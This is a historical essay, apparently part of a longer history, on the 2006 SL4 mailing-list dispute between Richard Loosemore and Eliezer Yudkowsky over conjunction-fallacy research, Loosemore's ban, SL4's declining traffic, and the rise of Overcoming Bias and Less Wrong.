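Hertwig and Gigerenzer then described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of the 20 students in one study broke the conjunction rule, and 3 of 23 did in another. A different group read about the same 200 women but estimated the "probability" that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller. In that group, 16 of 24 broke the rule.

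Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed that people make this error less often when asked for counts. They asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second question the higher figure. When they asked another group how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did so. They thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's last result counts against this explanation, since those students also had 200 women to picture. But the groups were small, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer accepted that asking for numbers instead of rankings accounted for about 30 percentage points of the improvement.

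Their studies also weaken the dice bet as evidence. They cite an objection that students may have thought they were betting on the *number* of greens and reds, not their order. On that reading GRGRRR is the best choice, with a chance of 0.082 in six rolls against 0.041 for RGRRR in five. Only a careless reader would make this mistake, since the instructions include the words "sequence" and "successive rolls", but the bet still excludes only the "not a feminist" reading and not every misunderstanding.

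Hertwig and Kahneman later designed experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), one point in dispute was the word "and". Hertwig thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as an invitation to "friends and neighbors" includes friends who live far away. He proposed "bank tellers who are feminists" or "and are feminists" instead. Mellers and colleagues found that asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the effect with any of the phrases. When they took out the unrelated filler statements, the effect disappeared with Hertwig's two phrases. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

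Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated part of this work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, with a far larger sample and a preregistered plan. They divided 1,032 people among four conditions and compared "and" with "and are". The Linda effect appeared again, and they found no support for the idea that the ambiguity of "and" caused it. But a second invented character, James, produced no conjunction effect. FORRT, an organization that keeps a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

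Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues also found the error in a task with no life story. They showed people videos of physical events and asked how likely it was that one thing, or two things together, would happen next. In the first experiment, 60 participants consistently rated the combination as more likely than the single event. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the wrong answers to the Linda problem, more in some versions than in others, but it does not explain all of them. The misunderstanding that Loosemore proposed is one of the less likely candidates.

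### Are the shortcuts defects?

Loosemore thought the literature treated these mental processes as "dumb, maladaptive strategies". He believed they might be parts of powerful mechanisms that do not use logic but are essential to the mind. Yudkowsky replied that heuristics such as representativeness often give useful results. Tversky and Kahneman support him on this point. They compared their work to the study of optical illusions, which shows how normal vision works, and wrote that their approach "neither assumes nor entails that people are perceptually or cognitively inept".

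Other writers were less careful. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop collect some of the bleakest statements about human reasoning, including the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's that the mind is "not built to work by the rules of probability". They argue that the two camps of psychologists agree about much more than their rhetoric suggests. Loosemore and Yudkowsky also agreed about much more than their rhetoric suggests. Both thought that quick judgments of fit are usually useful. Such judgments can still lead people to choose the worse dice bet.

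Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether each other's experts were relevant. Loosemore said he had discussed these issues at length with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, and named several others who he thought would share his view. Yudkowsky looked up Oaksford and Philip Johnson-Laird, saw no evidence that either had ever worked on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore had never heard of the field.

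Neither Oaksford nor Johnson-Laird belonged to Tversky and Kahneman's research program, but Oaksford's work was directly relevant to Loosemore's argument. Chater and Oaksford's *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* proposes a "radical reinterpretation" of reasoning experiments usually taken as proof of irrationality. Johnson-Laird was an odd choice for the test, because Loosemore had said that he criticized Johnson-Laird's work. Even so, Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper cites a study by Johnson-Laird and Peter Wason on why people follow a logical rule in familiar settings but not in abstract ones.

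Yudkowsky also checked only two of the names on Loosemore's list. Another was Mellers, who had arbitrated between Hertwig and Kahneman five years earlier. Yudkowsky had better reason to suspect that Loosemore, despite his list of colleagues, did not know the Linda experiments well. Loosemore had presented the "not a feminist" reading without any sign of knowing that the original paper had tested it.

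### AGI and Kurzweil's forecasts

Loosemore's larger worry was that AGI researchers who saw human thinking as badly designed, and wanted to replace it with probability calculations, would overlook evidence that human thinking does something more powerful. Yudkowsky's August reply did not address this.

The experiments do not settle the argument either, because comparing people's answers with a rule provides little evidence of how a machine ought to reach its answers. A designer could give a machine human-like shortcuts and still use probability theory to find where they fail, much as the engineer in Yudkowsky's 2005 example used a measure of lift to judge a wing. Loosemore needed evidence that a mind cannot keep the shortcuts without making the mistakes. Results from graduate students who had taken statistics suggest that it partly can, since only 36% of them broke the rule when they rated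 the two statements side by side. But when Tversky and Kahneman put the same two statements in a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule. Training seems to help mainly when people notice that one statement includes the other.

The conjunction fallacy is rarely obvious in forecasts, so Yudkowsky's warning was worth giving. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional analysts about the coming year. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high, because the combination made a plausible story.

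This shows that Kurzweil's readers might find his details too persuasive, but not that Kurzweil had made the mistake himself. Loosemore was happy for Yudkowsky to attack any forecast that depended on all its details being true. But he pointed out that a futurist may instead be offering several partly separate arguments, and then extra detail can make the conclusion more probable. If three independent routes to AI each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that all three work is less than 3%, but the chance that at least one does is about 66%. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his August draft, where he wrote that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, and that humanity could go extinct in any of several ways.

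Yudkowsky's example from Kurzweil was reverse-engineering the brain. This detail made Kurzweil's forecast less probable if the forecast depended on it, but more probable if it was one route among several. Somebody would have had to go through *The Singularity Is Near* argument by argument to find out which it was, and neither man did that on the list.

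## Loosemore's ban and the move to other lists and blogs

By late August the quarrel about the Linda problem had turned into one about Loosemore himself. On August 25, Yudkowsky told the list that Loosemore was "not even aware of who works in the field and who does not". He said he would not use the word "bluffing", because Loosemore had no idea that heuristics and biases existed as a field and so could not know that he had been reading about something else.

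In a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's message, Loosemore said that he knew Oaksford from Bangor and Warwick. He also said that he had analyzed Johnson-Laird's work at length in 1987 and that one of Johnson-Laird's students had largely agreed with his criticisms of it. He relied on these contacts when he denied that Yudkowsky had given the mainstream view, although he called his understanding of several of the researchers he cited "limited" and did not say that he had run experiments on the conjunction fallacy.

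On Saturday evening Loosemore reposted his May argument about Linda as the ninth part of his collected writings. The message ended with the remark that "cognitive dissonance trumps rationality" and did not answer what Yudkowsky had written the day before.

From this point the account relies on later recollections, most of them from an online argument in 2012. Loosemore recalled offering to submit the dispute to an outside expert, whom anyone could propose, and to accept the verdict. Soon afterward Yudkowsky banned him, and a short time later told the members to stop discussing the matter. Loosemore described this order once as forbidding discussion of him and once as ending discussion of the topic.

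Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute by 2012, cited one SL4 message to show what had led to the ban. It is number 15,895 in the archive, filed under August 2006, and comes 76 messages after the ninth part of Loosemore's writings. The break therefore probably came within five days of that Saturday. The list averaged about nine messages a day between Loosemore's first message about Linda in May and Yudkowsky's message of August 25, and at least 16 a day in the last days of August.

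### Incompetence, dishonesty and arbitration

Yudkowsky later said he had banned Loosemore for presenting himself as an experienced cognitive scientist who knew the conjunction fallacy thoroughly, which Yudkowsky considered plainly untrue. There is a reasonable case for the ban. Most people on a list about AI could not check what psychologists had found, so they relied on whoever told them. A member who misreports a field and cites eminent names in support can mislead more people than one who admits to guessing. The list's owner might also lose patience when he corrects an argument and the same text is posted again the next day.

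The charge of dishonesty is harder to defend. On August 25 Yudkowsky had attributed Loosemore's mistakes to ignorance. According to one later commenter, he then inferred that Loosemore was lying about being a cognitive scientist, because Loosemore did not know a variant of a well-known reasoning experiment by Peter Wason. The commenter thought this a poor inference, because people forget obvious things in heated arguments, some cognitive scientists are incompetent, and a man inventing his credentials would be unlikely to volunteer that he had no graduate students to teach.

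Muehlhauser repeated the charge in April 2012. He told Loosemore that one of his comments was misleading "to the point of being dishonest", and compared it to the messages that had led to the ban. Loosemore denied being dishonest on either occasion and accused Yudkowsky of quoting him out of context to make it seem that he had said things he had not. A reader with the username Hul-Gil read what survived of the debate and concluded that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about, but seemed "somewhat dishonest", or at least extremely imprecise.

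Loosemore believed that Yudkowsky banned him to stop the arbitration. Loosemore's offer of arbitration counts in his favor, since a man who knew he was bluffing would be foolish to invite an expert to examine him. Two of the commenters in 2012 thought it obnoxious to call for a referee in an argument that facts and logic should settle, but that seems too harsh, because the two men disagreed partly about what a body of research had found, and a specialist could have told them. Hertwig and Kahneman had used an arbiter in their own dispute about the Linda problem. In June Yudkowsky had himself asked the members of several lists for an "outside opinion" on whether he was treating Hibbard fairly.

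But Yudkowsky had little reason to fear the verdict. An expert would almost certainly have agreed with him about the "not a feminist" reading, but might have been less favorable to him on the side issue of Oaksford's relevance. It is at least as likely that he had lost patience with Loosemore, and that the offer happened to come just before he acted.

Some people agreed with Yudkowsky about the science but still objected to the ban. One former member regarded him as "basically correct" but thought the punishment quite disproportionate. The former member pointed out that Yudkowsky had never banned another person on SL4 who had misunderstood arguments about Gödel's theorems for years and wasted many members' time. Another reader, who was 16 in 2006 and could not follow all the technical details, thought it very unlikely that Yudkowsky had lied and considered Loosemore a crank.

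A third commenter blamed both men but thought Yudkowsky should not have made the decision, because he was Loosemore's main opponent. This objection holds whoever was right about Linda. When one side of an argument expels the other, the members cannot easily tell whether he is removing a nuisance or an awkward critic. Yudkowsky made this even harder by telling them to stop discussing the matter.

By 2012 Loosemore had made his accusation much broader, calling the Singularity Institute's supporters a "cult-like community" that ruthlessly suppressed dissent. He said they had brought up the ban against him for six years. Muehlhauser answered that he had long disagreed with Yudkowsky about issues fundamental to the institute, and that Yudkowsky had still suggested him as its executive director. Others pointed out that large numbers of readers had upvoted the essay they were all commenting on,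 a severe critique of the institute by the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky. Loosemore replied that the institute was polite to Karnofsky because it wanted the money he controlled. That might explain how its staff behaved, but most of the people voting did not work there.

One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had been more hostile to Loosemore than he usually was to critics. Loosemore said that the ban had come at the end of a long series of derogatory remarks. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky warned readers that Loosemore was a "known permanent idiot". Loosemore asked whether Yudkowsky would like to discuss that with him or with his attorney.

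### Did the ban empty the list?

Phil Goetz, who had read many of the emails at the time, recalled that Loosemore disagreed often and undiplomatically, and that Yudkowsky dismissed him as a stupid troll instead of dealing with his arguments. By his account, traffic on SL4 then fell for months, "probably because most participants felt disgusted by the affair", and many people switched to a new list that Goertzel started.

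The archive numbers its messages in order, so subtracting one message's number from a later one's gives the traffic between them. The counts below use three messages: the Singularity Institute's bulletin *The SIAI Voice* (2004), which went out on the list in May 2004; Yudkowsky's announcement of the first Summit; and a notice about the 2008 Summit.

| Period | Messages | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
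| May 2004 to April 13, 2006 | 5,975 | about 260 |
| April 13 to August 25, 2006 | 1,245 | about 280 |
| August 25, 2006 to September 2, 2008 | 3,529 | about 145 |

Goetz was right that SL4 became quieter. Its traffic was steady or rising slightly before the ban, then averaged about half as much over the next two years. The list was still active, however, with 145 messages a month, or nearly five a day.

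These averages do not show when the decline began, and Goetz's explanation depends on that. The two-year total would be the same if SL4 had kept up its old pace until the blog Overcoming Bias opened on November 20, 2006, and then settled at about 127 messages a month. In that case, the ban would have had no effect. The old pace is less likely to have lasted until August 2007, when Yudkowsky began to blog every day, because that would leave fewer than 400 messages for the following 13 months, or about one a day. The decline therefore probably started before his daily blogging, but it could have started with the ban, with the opening of Overcoming Bias, or sometime in between.

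A sharp fall in posts in September would not prove that members were disgusted. Loosemore had posted a great deal and drawn replies, so the list would have become quieter without him even if nobody else had left. One person who answered Goetz in 2012 added that members sometimes withdraw after a dramatic quarrel, whoever was at fault.

Goetz's memory of a new list is also hard to confirm. Goertzel later wrote that he started two lists in 2004, one about AGI and one about the Singularity. The AGI list was running before the ban, because Yudkowsky sent it a copy of his June reply to Hibbard. The Singularity list better fits what Goetz remembered. By October 2006 its members were discussing the same questions as SL4. On October 4 Joshua Fox challenged them to argue that a Singularity was very unlikely this century. Another member offered an article from *Skeptic* magazine, and Matt Mahoney replied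 that the article greatly exaggerated the complexity of the brain. He argued that the "program" for a brain cannot be larger than the DNA that describes it, which holds at most six billion bits.

If Goertzel's date is right, the Singularity list was two years old when Loosemore was banned, although it may have been new to the people who joined it that fall. Goertzel could also have misremembered when he started one of the two lists. Joining his list did not mean leaving SL4. Two years later, Fox still used SL4 to post *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*.

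### Overcoming Bias

Less than three months after the ban, the economist Robin Hanson opened the blog Overcoming Bias. In June he had questioned whether a single AI could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. The blog's subject was bias in human thinking, which Loosemore and Yudkowsky had fallen out over. According to its founding statement, it would explore how people can "better believe what is true" when their minds tend toward overconfidence and wishful thinking, and tend to convince them that they have already corrected for these faults. Its contributors planned to spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on how to be less biased in general, and to discuss statistical tools and social institutions as well as psychology. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, sponsored the blog.

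A notice from the blog's first week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), lists Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the founders. In Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*, one contributor counted 14 authors and described five of them, including himself, as "usual suspects" from the study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

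The LessWrong wiki's page on *Overcoming Bias* lists the blog's early posts by date. On November 20 Hanson explained how to join and asked whether adults hide sociobiology from children as they hide sex. The next day Finney posted a quiz, based on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, that sorted readers into "foxes", who think flexibly, and "hedgehogs". In his first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", on November 22, Yudkowsky argued that people can train their minds as they train their muscles. Hanson wrote 24 of the 48 posts listed up to December 14, Finney wrote nine and Yudkowsky five. None of the titles mentions AI. In its first weeks, then, the blog gave SL4's members a place to discuss bias but did little to replace their arguments about superintelligence.

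Readers also had less control over discussion on Overcoming Bias than on SL4. An SL4 subscriber could start any subject, as Loosemore did when he posted his collected writings in at least nine parts. On Overcoming Bias anyone could comment on most posts, but anyone who wanted to write posts had to send Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay, and he chose among them. Comments had to be polite, on topic and not very long. Later rules, on the blog's *About* page, limited comments to 500 words and asked commenters not to let their names appear more than twice among the ten latest comments. The page also warned that the blog might ban "trollers". A critic as persistent as Loosemore would have found it harder to post as much there as on SL4, even if nobody banned him.

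Open comments still let strangers argue with the authors. Under one early post, a reader questioned whether people should overcome bias at all. Yudkowsky answered on Overcoming Bias that the question was legitimate, but that he wanted to overcome bias and would go on to look for techniques.

Former members gave practical reasons for preferring the blog. One was willing to subscribe to SL4 but commented on Overcoming Bias instead, believing that many potential readers would not bother to subscribe to the list. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thought that subscribing was a smaller problem than SL4's repetition, shortage of links and lack of moderation. He especially complained about one member's endless misunderstandings of basic computer science. Goetz believed that people left because Yudkowsky had expelled somebody, but Branwen's complaint suggests that some wanted Yudkowsky to intervene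 more often.

Yudkowsky had his own reason to blog. In *overcoming bias*, a page on his website, he says he suspected that he could write faster if he made himself publish every day. He posted daily on the blog Overcoming Bias from August 2007 to May 2009, and it drew about 250,000 page views a month. In November 2007 Foreign Policy (2007) recommended it alongside blogs on economics and world trade, as a source of daily tips against self-deception. Readers who came to the blog that way were unlikely to join SL4, an email list for people who had already accepted the wildest forecasts.

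Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to Less Wrong, a new community blog, and brought his old posts to give it some initial content. Wei Dai followed. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told another of his mailing lists that he now spent most of his online discussion time at Less Wrong, and invited its members to join him. He warned them that newcomers should have a good grasp of Bayesian reasoning and of heuristics and biases before posting, and especially before getting into arguments, which was much the same demand Yudkowsky had made of Loosemore.

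### The end of SL4

On March 13, 2011, Branwen proposed on SL4 that Yudkowsky formally close it. He saw no shame in shutting down a long-defunct list, and wanted somebody to save the old messages and turn off the mailing software. The response was mixed and muted. In a second email he compared SL4's traffic with its successors' and found Less Wrong was roughly a thousand times more active.

When Branwen reported this on Less Wrong, the readers who remembered SL4 cared mainly about the archive. One of them listed things worth keeping, including Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Corwin's partial transcript of an AI-box experiment. Dai offered to copy everything to Google Groups if someone could supply the original mail files, since his own went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for them a few years earlier and got no reply. Branwen doubted that Yudkowsky would keep paying for the list's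 web address forever, and guessed that the site would disappear by 2030 at the latest.

He had promised to wait a month for further discussion and then leave. SL4 was still open when he unsubscribed, but he reported that only spam had arrived since his second email.
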